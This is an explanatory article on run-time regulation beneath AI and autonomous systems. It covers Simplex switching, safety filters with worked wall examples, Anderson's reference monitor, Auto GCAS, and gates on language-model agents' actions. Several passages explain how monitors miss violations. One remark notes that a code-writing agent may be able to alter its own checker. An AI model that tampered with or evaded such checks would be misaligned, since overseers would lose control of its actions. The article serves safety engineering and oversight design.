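# Run-time monitoring and regulation beneath AI systems

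## What does it mean to regulate an AI system from beneath?

Run-time regulation keeps a machine within set limits while it operates, using a second, usually simpler mechanism that can correct or block what the machine is about to do. Aircraft and shared computers have used such mechanisms for decades. They matter for AI because neural networks now control equipment and software, and nobody can check in advance what a large network will do in every situation.

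*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models that together control a humanoid robot. One plans tasks that may last several minutes, and the other turns camera images and words into movements of the whole body. When someone asks for a watering can to go into a bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it over. Suppose the builder adds a separate circuit, with its own speed sensor, that keeps the robot's hands below 0.25 metres per second whatever the models command. The models still control where a hand goes and what it picks up, but the circuit limits how fast the hand can move.

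The models in this arrangement are the *primary controller*, the capable but unverified part that normally decides what to do. In other systems, the primary controller is a human pilot or a language model that operates software tools. The circuit is a *regulator*, the whole layer that observes a system and intervenes to keep it within set limits.

### Holding a quantity and enforcing a limit

Regulators work by feedback. A sensor measures a quantity, a comparator compares the measurement with a reference value, an actuator changes the quantity in response, and the cycle repeats. In a thermostat, the reference is the *set point*, the temperature at which the loop holds the room. If r is the set point and y is the measured temperature, the error is e = r − y. The simplest controller sets the heating power u in proportion to the error, u = K·e, where K is a constant called the gain. With a set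 point of 20 degrees, a room at 18 degrees gets twice the heating of a room at 19.

Unlike a thermostat, the speed circuit has a ceiling and no target. Its rule is v_out = min(v_proposed, v_max). If the network proposes 0.1 metres per second, the circuit passes the command unchanged; if it proposes 2, the circuit sends 0.25 to the motors. A thermostat acts whenever the room drifts to either side of the set point, so its designer has to know what temperature people want. The designer of a speed cap needs to know only the speed at which the robot becomes dangerous. That takes much less knowledge than choosing the right speed for a robot that may be tidying a room one hour and packing boxes the next. This is the main reason a simple regulator can sit under a complicated controller.

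A circuit can cap a commanded speed by changing the command at once, but limiting a robot's position is harder because the robot takes time to stop. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared travels 0.15 metres before it starts braking and another 0.375 metres before it stops. To keep it out of a zone around a person, the circuit has to command braking while the robot is still more than half a metre outside that zone. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, likewise calls for monitors that detect impending violations and switch to the safety controller early enough to preserve safe operation.

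### Watching, verifying and assuring

Brat and Pai also distinguish three terms that the literature tends to use interchangeably. *Run-time monitoring* is the observation of a system, its functions or its environment while the system executes. *Run-time verification* is a form of monitoring in which the monitor's response is the result of a verification procedure that runs on its inputs during operation. For example, a program might test each new sensor reading against a precisely written rule. *Run-time assurance* is monitoring together with one or more functions that the monitoring triggers, such as recovery, a warning alarm or a shutdown. Brat and Pai treat the first two terms as synonyms for most purposes, so the main distinction is between observing a system and acting on what the monitor observes.

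Even that criterion is broad, because a warning alarm is enough to count as run-time assurance. For example, a GPS receiver can compare redundant distance measurements from the satellites, detect a faulty signal and issue an alert. An alarm like this leaves the response to whoever hears it, whereas a regulator in the stricter sense also changes what happens next.

The NASA schematic for regulating a system from beneath has four parts. Input assurance makes sure that trusted data reach the right functions. The *monitor* observes the system and checks whether it is about to break a limit. Decision logic disconnects the complex function when the monitor signals that it should, and the *fallback*, a simpler trusted behaviour, takes over. The fallback may offer a reduced service because its purpose is to keep the system safe, not to complete the task. Switching to it at the right moment is a separate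 design problem.

### Where "beneath" is

A regulator lies beneath the primary controller if it has final control over actions and keeps working without the controller's cooperation. Brat and Pai cite an example already in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on military aircraft. When the system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it alerts the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and steers the aircraft onto a safe trajectory, so it works even when the pilot is unconscious.

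Simple behaviours that run beneath more complex ones have a well-known precedent in robotics. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a robot's control system from stacked layers. The usual design was a chain from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and the robot could not run until every link existed. In Brooks's design, level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, and level 2 picks out distant places that look reachable and heads for them. Brooks debugged level 0 thoroughly and never altered it afterwards. Its modules treated sonar echoes as repulsive forces and steered the robot away, and a separate module sent a halt signal to the motor whenever something appeared dead ahead.

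Higher layers could read data from level 0, the lowest layer, and replace signals inside it, which is why Brooks called the design a *subsumption architecture*. Level 0 "continues to run unaware of the layer above it". If a higher layer failed to produce a result in time, the lower ones still produced sensible movement. The physical robot hit nothing during several hours of autonomous operation, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

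This robot only partly meets the definition above. Its collision avoidance worked without help from the upper layers, but an upper layer could suppress a lower one. In the wiring Brooks describes, the wandering layer overrides the steering command but not the halt signal, so in practice the robot kept something close to a final veto on collisions. However, this protection depended on how this particular robot was wired, and the architecture did not enforce it.

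Later builders objected to this. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Gat describes two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of suppressing their results. Both ran many dozens of trials without failing, while Herbert, a subsumption robot that fetched soda cans, has no record of a flawless run. The comparison is weak evidence about layering because, as Gat concedes, Herbert's job was much more ambitious. The design that became standard in the following years put fast feedback loops between sensors and actuators at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them.

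The word "beneath" can mislead when applied to software. A language-model agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, produces text. Its request to delete a file has no effect until another program carries it out, so the natural place for a final check is between the model's output and that program. A check that allows or blocks one discrete action before it takes effect is called a *gate*. An engineer's diagram would usually show this gate above the model rather than beneath it.

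Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, places the whole layer "above the model and below the application" and says it must have three properties. It operates during execution, with a continuous view of the agent's state and intermediate outputs. It intervenes actively, for example by changing the context that the model receives, triggering a recovery or enforcing a policy. It also takes account of the execution history, not just the current prompt. As with a thermostat, the layer intervenes based on what it observes, then observes the result. The definition excludes software that only runs model calls efficiently, orchestration frameworks that set the steps in advance, logs for later analysis, and filters that act on finished output.

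This is a broader notion than regulation. The layer's aims include speed and efficiency as well as safety. Cruz's main example, a system called Adaptive Focus Memory, compresses and reweights the material in the model's context as a task proceeds, but it doesn't forbid anything. None of the three properties requires the layer to make the final decision or to be inaccessible to the agent.

### Anderson's three conditions

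Computer security faced the question of reach much earlier. In 1972 a panel studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Many would write and run their own programs, and the panel assumed that one user might be hostile. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), bases its answer on the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, this mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do, such as read a file but not write to it.

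Anderson sets three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to ensure that its analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise no one can know that it works in all cases. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* makes the last condition stricter by requiring that the mechanism can be proved correct. It also states that the checks apply to the operating system itself.

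The Honeywell 635, a computer of the time that ran the GCOS III supervisor, shows how the conditions work together. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor as the checker would not have met the conditions either. It and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers in several exercises had already broken in. The panel put little trust in such exercises as a test of safety, because hired attackers could reveal flaws, but if they found none, the system's security would remain unknown.

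Aviation engineers have similar requirements, but they are concerned with accidents, while Anderson was concerned with attacks. Brat and Pai want run-time assurance to be simpler than the system it observes, and want the monitor to be as independent of that system as possible, so that conditions that make the system fail do not also disable the monitor. A robot that misreads a sensor mainly needs the kind of protection used in aviation. An agent that can write and execute code is closer to Anderson's programmer, because it may be able to change the checker, whether or not anyone intended that.

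Simple monitors are also easier to verify. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common pattern in which a monitor can invalidate or disconnect the output of a complex function. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. In this pattern, designers can develop the monitor to level A and the complex function to something like level C, so that most of their effort goes into the simpler part. But checking whether a value lies in a permitted range may not be enough to tell whether a neural network's output is safe in its context. More elaborate monitoring can help, but Fenn and colleagues point out that the added complexity may make the monitor harder to verify. Cruz's layer has the same problem on a larger scale because it has to interpret a long execution history.

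A reference monitor could meet all three of Anderson's conditions and still enforce a bad list of permissions, because the list comes from an outside authority. The scheme also assumes that the computer has identified its users correctly and that the hardware works.

### How a limit differs from training

A run-time limit restricts what a network's outputs can cause, without changing the numerical weights inside the network. Training, the more familiar way to make an AI system behave, adjusts those weights and so changes what the network tends to do.

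The two are easy to confuse when both have the same visible result. According to Parada, the planning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can detect people nearby, call safety functions and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the safety of the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes similar behaviour and adds that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A stop that depends on the model fails if the model doesn't detect the person. A separate proximity sensor wired to the brakes can also fail, but it can still stop the robot when the model misses someone.

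Training can address hazards that no simple circuit can measure. In one example on the Google DeepMind page, a model analyzes a video of a child near an electrical outlet, a situation where a speed cap would not help. The model identifies the risk as electric shock and determines the last moment at which someone could intervene.

For hazards that a sensor can measure, the value of adding a regulator depends heavily on how independent it is of the model. Suppose a trained model proposes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 tasks, and a stop mechanism fails once in 1,000 tests. If the mechanism is no more likely to fail when the model goes wrong, a dangerous movement gets through about once in a million tasks. If the same blind spot in the same network causes both failures, the mechanism can fail every time it is needed, leaving the rate at once in 1,000.

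## How can a simple controller keep a complex one within safe limits?

A regulator that interrupts a neural network needs a safe behaviour to put in the network's place and a rule for when to switch. The best-known arrangement for this in control engineering is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a much simpler one that they can. The capable controller runs almost all the time, and the simple one takes over only when waiting longer could make it impossible to keep the machine within safe limits.

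In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed a form of forward recovery. When the complex software goes wrong, the system continues from its present state under simpler control, without returning to an earlier saved state. Physical machines leave little choice, since an aircraft, for example, cannot be returned to where it was a second ago. Sha offered this approach as an alternative to relying on variety, and questioned many engineers' belief that software is more robust when several teams write the same program separately, because they should not all make the same mistake.

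### The parts and the switching rule

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, build the architecture from much the same parts as the NASA schematic: a primary controller, a monitor, decision logic and a fallback. They describe several kinds of monitor. With one that tests the next state, a control cycle runs as follows:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
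2. The primary controller proposes a command, and the fallback computes its own command from the same measurements.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's command would produce by the end of the cycle. It then checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the decision logic passes on the primary controller's command. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

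Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its limits indefinitely. In each cycle, the machine carries out the proposed command only if that command leads to another such state. Otherwise the fallback acts, which also keeps the machine in such states. The machine therefore stays within its limits for as long as it runs.

This proof holds for any primary controller, even a tired pilot or a random number generator, so engineers can install a new version of a neural network without repeating the proof. They must still be right about everything else, including the sensor readings and the model used to predict how the machine will respond. If the floor is wet and the brakes grip less than predicted, the proof no longer applies.

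### Why staying within limits now is not enough

The *constraint set* contains all states in which the machine is currently within all its limits. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function φ of the state x that must not fall below zero, so x is in the constraint set when φ(x) ≥ 0 for every limit. In one of their examples, two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, so φ is the distance between them in metres minus 30.

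A pilot could satisfy that limit with 31 metres of separation while closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent would prevent a breach. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the *safe set*, which contains the states from which the machine can stay within its limits for all future time. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, because it has not hit anything, but not in the safe set.

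The safe set depends on how the machine can respond, so engineers cannot derive it from the limits alone. For example, a vehicle approaching a wall has a smaller safe set if its brakes are weaker. In a Simplex design, the relevant safe set is the one the chosen fallback can keep the machine within. This may be smaller than the *viability kernel*, the set that the best possible controller could maintain.

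### A vehicle approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a vehicle that drives straight at a wall and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. In metres and seconds, that is 1 metre per second squared. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. Braking to a stop takes v seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle travels another v²/2 metres. It stops in time if that is no more than d, which gives the rule

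v² ≤ 2d.

At 8 metres from the wall, the top safe speed is 4 metres per second, because 4² = 2 × 8. At 2 metres, it is 2 metres per second. If the fallback braked only half as hard, the rule would be v² ≤ d, and the top safe speed at 8 metres would drop to about 2.8 metres per second.

A monitor that checks this rule at regular intervals, and tests only the present state, can brake too late. Suppose it checks every half second. At a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 3.5 metres per second, the vehicle passes, since 3.5² is 12.25 and the limit is 16. The monitor therefore lets the primary controller continue, and it accelerates as hard as it can. Half a second later the vehicle is 6.125 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, so it needs 8 metres to stop. The monitor applies full braking, but the vehicle still hits the wall at about 1.9 metres per second.

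Both Simplex algorithms described by Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by testing the next state instead of the present one. Before the acceleration takes effect, the monitor computes that it would leave the vehicle at 6.125 metres and 4 metres per second. Because that state is unsafe, the monitor applies the brakes instead. The table shows what happens if the primary controller keeps commanding full acceleration.

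| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left after another half second of acceleration (m) | Distance then needed to stop (m) | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 8.000 | 3.5 | 6.125 | 8.000 | brake |
| 0.5 | 6.375 | 3.0 | 4.750 | 6.125 | brake |
| 1.0 | 5.000 | 2.5 | 3.625 | 4.500 | brake |
| 1.5 | 3.875 | 2.0 | 2.750 | 3.125 | brake |
| 2.0 | 3.000 | 1.5 | 2.125 | 2.000 | accelerate |
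| 2.5 | 2.125 | 2.0 | 1.000 | 3.125 | brake |

Another remedy is to keep testing the present state but add a margin for the worst that could happen before the next check. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, does this for a drone that has to stay inside a rectangular area. The regulator turns the drone back far enough from the boundary to allow for both its inertia and the farthest it can fly in one control period.

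The margin makes the regulator stricter. In the wall example, it lowers the top speed at 8 metres from 4 to about 3.1 metres per second, because the monitor must allow for the primary controller accelerating. A monitor that tests the proposed command can be less strict. At 8 metres and 3.5 metres per second, it forbids acceleration but lets the vehicle coast for half a second, because the vehicle could still stop in time afterwards.

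### Computing the safe set in advance or while the machine runs

For the vehicle and the wall, engineers can work out the safe set beforehand and store it as a formula, so the monitor has almost nothing to compute. Finding such a formula is difficult for most real machines, and the known methods scale poorly with the number of variables. They also tend to produce sets much smaller than the true one, so the regulator would intervene unnecessarily.

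The alternative is to simulate the fallback at run time. For each proposed command, the monitor predicts the next state, then computes the path the machine would follow from there under the fallback. The command passes only if the whole path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the machine can remain safely.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that the fallback path end in a condition the vehicle can safely maintain. When the vehicle is 6.125 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, one second of simulated braking leaves it 2.625 metres from the wall. A monitor that ended the simulation there would accept the command, although the vehicle is still moving at 3 metres per second and needs 4.5 metres to stop. Continuing the simulation until the vehicle stops would show the crash. A car or a helicopter can end its fallback at rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so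 designers use a circle that it can fly repeatedly. For spacecraft, they use a safe orbit.

Simulation is also easier to adapt to change. If an obstacle moves, the monitor needs only new inputs, whereas a stored safe set would need recalculating. However, errors in the model and the measurements accumulate along the simulated path, so predictions become less reliable further ahead. The computer also checks only a finite number of points on the path, so the machine could in principle break a limit between them. Designers can reduce that risk by using closer points or tighter limits. They can also combine the two methods by computing a small safe set in advance and simulating only the path that leads into it.

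Hobbs and colleagues describe a school of thought in which run-time simulation removes the usual need to verify the fallback thoroughly. The monitor checks every path the fallback proposes and stores the latest one that passed. If the fallback fails to find a new path, the machine can follow the stored one. Even a neural network could then propose the escape routes, because the safety proof rests on the monitor and its model of the machine.

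### Handing control back

In the table above, the regulator brakes for two seconds, allows half a second of acceleration, then brakes again. It does this because it is *unlatched*, so it returns control as soon as the test passes. Such rapid switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. A *latched* regulator keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. For example, it might brake until the vehicle stops, which would happen 1.875 metres from the wall. It could also release control after a fixed time or when a human operator decides.

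Latching makes the intervention steadier but interrupts the task for longer. Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands near the edge of the safe set, or use a regulator that makes small continuous corrections without switching.

### When the software produces no command

The switching rule covers bad commands, but complex software can also produce a command too late or not at all. A drone that receives no command while it flies towards a boundary is in as much danger as one that receives a bad command.

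de Niza and colleagues add a second mechanism for this. The operating system gives each task a fixed amount of processor time per control period and reserves a small part of it for a piece of verified code. If the main software has not finished when its share runs out, the verified code sends a simple default command, such as an order to hover. The main software may still finish later, with a command based on old sensor readings, so the designer also has to decide whether to use or discard it.

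In their laboratory test, a person steered a small drone with a game controller while motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The team points out that a person's commands are as unpredictable as those of a learned controller, because nobody can model them at design time. The regulator, which checked each command against the boundary, sometimes took too long, and the team could never guarantee a maximum running time. When the check was late, the default hover command kept the drone inside the area.

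### Auto GCAS

The strongest evidence that this kind of switching works in service comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a latched Simplex regulator with a human pilot as the primary controller. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

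The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a fallback recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a profile of the terrain ahead, built from stored elevation data. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the terrain. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognise from their training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres.

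The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting subsystem has failed. If the navigation unit reported the wrong attitude, for example, a "pull up" could drive an inverted aircraft into the ground. To avoid interfering, the system must not activate during landing, and the pilot can turn it off. The developers accepted less protection against collisions in these situations to avoid dangerous or unwelcome interventions.

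Their reason was how pilots would respond to false alarms. Any monitor can make two kinds of error. It can stop a permitted action (a *false alarm*) or let a forbidden one through (a *miss*). One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. With the system off, every later emergency would be a miss. The balance is different for lift doors, where a miss could injure someone but a person who meets a false alarm can usually take the stairs.

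In a 1995 study of what counts as a needless intervention, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers classed an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which starting a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. The threshold is meant to ensure that the system acts only when the pilot will not, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. For low-level flight, pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety margins, but this gives less protection.

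In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from the instructor had no effect. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalls waking to the word "recover", seeing the ground approach and pulling up. The system had already begun the recovery by then, and the pilot's input added to it.

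By that August, the system had saved four pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's latest count as 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the official page of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which co-developed the system, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and says the system can prevent 98 percent of such fatal F-16 crashes. Neither count is dated, and both cover only rescues. Calculating how often the system fails or intervenes needlessly would also require the number of missed collisions and false fly-ups.

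Use of the system is still spreading. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft.

The record of Auto GCAS applies only partly to AI. The system enforces a limit that a computer can calculate from a map, the aircraft's position and its known performance, and its fallback is a manoeuvre that pilots already trusted. It also lets the primary controller, the pilot, turn it off. That is reasonable for a trained pilot, but a designer would be unlikely to give an unverified neural network the same control.

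### A neural network that steers on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which the primary controller was learned. A neural network estimated from camera images how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering followed that estimate. The regulator had to keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping it unnecessarily.

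Certification rules make such a network hard to approve by itself. Developers of aviation software have to show that a program does everything in its requirements and nothing else. They usually do this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace a learned weight that way. Collins therefore left the network as it was and tried to keep any surprising behaviour from affecting safety.

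Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without the neural network. The preferred one integrated the velocity from GPS. Another found the centreline with conventional image processing, and its estimate could also correct the GPS position. If neither was available, the third calculated the position from accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. One program selected the position monitor with the highest confidence, and another used that monitor's estimate to choose a command: normal, slow or halt. The developers generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

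The slow command, an addition to the basic design, lets the regulator respond to a doubtful situation without blocking the runway. At lower speed, the aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network and monitors have more time to improve their estimates.

The team provoked failures by using badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. Another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations covered only selected failures, so they don't establish how often the monitors would miss an error or stop the aircraft unnecessarily. They do show that a regulator can catch an error in a network's perception if it has another way to measure the same quantity. Cofer asks whether that is always possible, since for some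 tasks the monitor and the fallback might be as hard to verify as the network.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The Simplex pattern entered aviation standards through ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017. The standard gives methods for bounding the flight behaviour of drones that contain complex functions, and it was the first ASTM standard on run-time assurance for such aircraft. Its architecture has monitors for the complex function, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. The second version also allows regulators that adjust commands without switching.

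The standard, as quoted in Brat and Pai's NASA recommendations, requires the designer to develop the regulator's components to the level of assurance that the system safety assessment calls for, so a regulator that prevents a crash into a crowd would need stronger evidence than one that prevents a small drone from getting lost over an empty field. Brat and Pai add their own requirement that developers verify that the fallback works from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it.

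The commercial attraction is that the complex function becomes easier to update. According to Cofer, the goal was a standard good enough that the US aviation regulator would let manufacturers change that function after initial certification without recertifying the whole vehicle. This could save a great deal of work when the function is a neural network that developers retrain often.

Recovery functions can conflict, for example when a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. One experimental design copies human pilots and deals with the most critical danger first. It is modular and easy to extend, but the drone may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. An integrated regulator can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

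Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using run-time assurance where it is unnecessary, because it adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target. They recommend leaving the regulator out if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the complex one exhaustively.

### Simplex for learned controllers in 2026

The basic structure has changed little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assure vehicles and robots that rely on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and image analysis. At run time, the design uses a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks a learned controller and a verified safe controller takes over when the monitor detects a violation.

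Zheng and colleagues are mainly concerned with the information the monitor receives. The rule for the wall needs a distance and a speed, which sensors can measure directly. A rule about pedestrians first needs something to recognise them, usually another neural network. If that network misses someone, the monitor can apply its rule perfectly and still let the vehicle drive on. Zheng and colleagues want perception systems to produce an explicit description of objects and their positions, with the uncertainty of each item, and to report "unknown" when the evidence is poor. A regulator could then slow the vehicle when it lacks information, much as the Collins system did. The proposal is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that the description will still contain perception errors.

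Tsai and Hariri (2026) test a different weakness in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave simulated cars a route with checkpoints, restricted zones and a limited travel budget, then introduced faults into the high-level commands. A faulty command might make a car skip a checkpoint while still keeping a safe distance from everything around it. They ran each method 108 times. The cars completed 44 percent of their missions both without a regulator and with a Simplex regulator that guarded against collisions and similar dangers. The Simplex regulator detected none of the mission faults.

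The Simplex regulator had no rules about checkpoints or zones, so its score on the mission faults is unsurprising. Comparing two monitors that did have those rules is more informative. The first checked only the mission's current state. It detected faults at a rate of 0.41 and intervened about 30 times per run, but mission success stayed at 44 percent because it often acted after the mission had become hard to rescue. The second predicted where each command would lead, as in the corrected wall example. It intervened about five times per run and raised success to 73 percent. Violations of restricted zones fell from 0.31 to 0.15 per run.

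In the main experiment, a rule-based planner with artificial faults supplied the commands, so the result is better evidence about monitoring than about learned controllers. Tsai and Hariri also ran a pilot of 36 runs per method in which a pretrained neural network supplied the commands. The network had learned to drive on a highway, and it did not solve the mission-fault benchmark on its own either.

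## How can a regulator correct an action without taking over?

In a Simplex regulator, either the primary controller or the fallback is in control. A *safety filter* instead changes the primary controller's proposed command only as much as needed to keep the machine in its safe set. If a neural network drives a robot too fast towards a wall, the filter slows the robot but otherwise lets the network steer.

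### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. On the edge, h is zero, so the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 and h cannot fall any further. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays there.

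Take a robot whose speed the controller commands directly. Let h be the robot's distance d from a wall, in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at rate v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5·d.

The filter limits the robot's approach speed, in metres per second, to half its distance in metres. At 4 metres, it cuts a command of 3 metres per second to 2. At 10 metres, the limit is 5, so the same command passes unchanged.

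Suppose the robot starts 10 metres from the wall and the network keeps commanding 3 metres per second. The robot holds that speed until it is 6 metres away, then starts to slow down. Two seconds later it is 2.2 metres away and moving at 1.1 metres per second. After another two seconds it is 0.8 metres away and moving at 0.4. It keeps getting closer but never reaches the wall.

The constant α determines how early and how sharply the filter intervenes. With α at 2 per second, the robot could hold 3 metres per second until it was only 1.5 metres away. It would then have to slow down at 6 metres per second squared, four times the rate it needs when α is 0.5. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a common trade-off between a gradual correction that starts well inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge.

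### The optimisation at each step

When a machine can move in several directions, many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the proposal by solving a small optimisation problem in every control cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where u_des is the proposed command and u is the command the filter sends, which must lie within the range of the motors. Each further limit adds another condition. Hobbs and colleagues call such regulators *active set invariance filters*, because an invariant set is one that a machine never leaves once it is inside.

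Suppose that, 4 metres from the wall, the network commands 3 metres per second towards it and 1 metre per second sideways. The closest permitted command is 2 metres per second towards the wall and still 1 sideways. With a single limit, the filter needs no optimisation software, because it only has to remove the excess velocity towards the obstacle. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a short formula for such cases.

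### Why the correction is gradual

In the earlier wall example, the unlatched Simplex regulator switched between full braking and full acceleration. A filter avoids this switching because the range of commands it permits changes smoothly with the machine's state.

The vehicle in that example could accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. Distance alone no longer works as h for such a vehicle, because a change in acceleration has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. A function that does work is h = 2d − v², which is zero or positive exactly when the vehicle can still stop in time. If a is the acceleration towards the wall and α is again 0.5, the condition becomes

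a ≤ (2d − v²)/(4v) − 1.

When the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, it may still accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second it must brake at 0.42 metres per second squared or more, and at 3.5 it must brake at 0.73 or more. At 4 metres per second, the top safe speed at that distance, it must brake at its maximum rate of 1 metre per second squared.

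This smoothness makes the filter slightly stricter. At 3.5 metres per second, a Simplex monitor that tested the next state would let the vehicle coast for another half second, whereas the filter already makes it brake. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same difference when they simulated both kinds of regulator on this problem. The filter also needs more computation because it must calculate how each command would change h.

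### What a filter needs

A filter works only if h is valid, which means that in every state in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition. For h = 2d − v², full braking always satisfies it. If the brakes wear down to half their power, h is no longer valid. At a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second, the condition would require braking at 1 metre per second squared, but the brakes could deliver only 0.5, so the optimisation would have no solution.

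*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore says that a filter needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Hobbs and colleagues give the same advice, although the basic filter, unlike a Simplex regulator, can run without a fallback. The survey also recommends up-to-date estimates of the machine's state, with justified bounds on their error. If the robot in the first example overestimates its distance from the wall by half a metre, the filter still lets it move at 0.25 metres per second when it hits the wall.

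The filter also needs a model of how the machine responds to commands. When the model is imperfect, designers can allow for the worst case. If the wheels may move the robot up to 0.2 metres per second faster than commanded, the rule becomes v ≤ 0.5·d − 0.2. The speed limit at 4 metres drops from 2 to 1.8 metres per second, and at less than 0.4 metres the robot has to back away.

The barrier condition assumes continuous correction, but a computer corrects only at intervals. If the filter recalculates every half second, the robot 4 metres from the wall moves to 3 metres, then to 2.25, and so on. If it recalculates every three seconds, the robot keeps travelling at 2 metres per second and hits the wall after two seconds, before the next correction. Yang and colleagues proved that this error shrinks as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of a hundredth of a second or less short enough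 for simulated training.

### Predictive filters

A *predictive safety filter* plans a short way ahead. In each cycle, it searches for a sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the proposal, keeps the predicted path within the limits, and ends in a state from which a known fallback can keep the machine safe. The filter sends only the first command and plans again in the next cycle.

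Like the run-time simulation in some Simplex regulators, this spares the designer from finding a formula for a large safe set, but the computer has to solve a larger problem in every cycle. A hybrid method simulates the fallback's path and applies barrier conditions to points along it.

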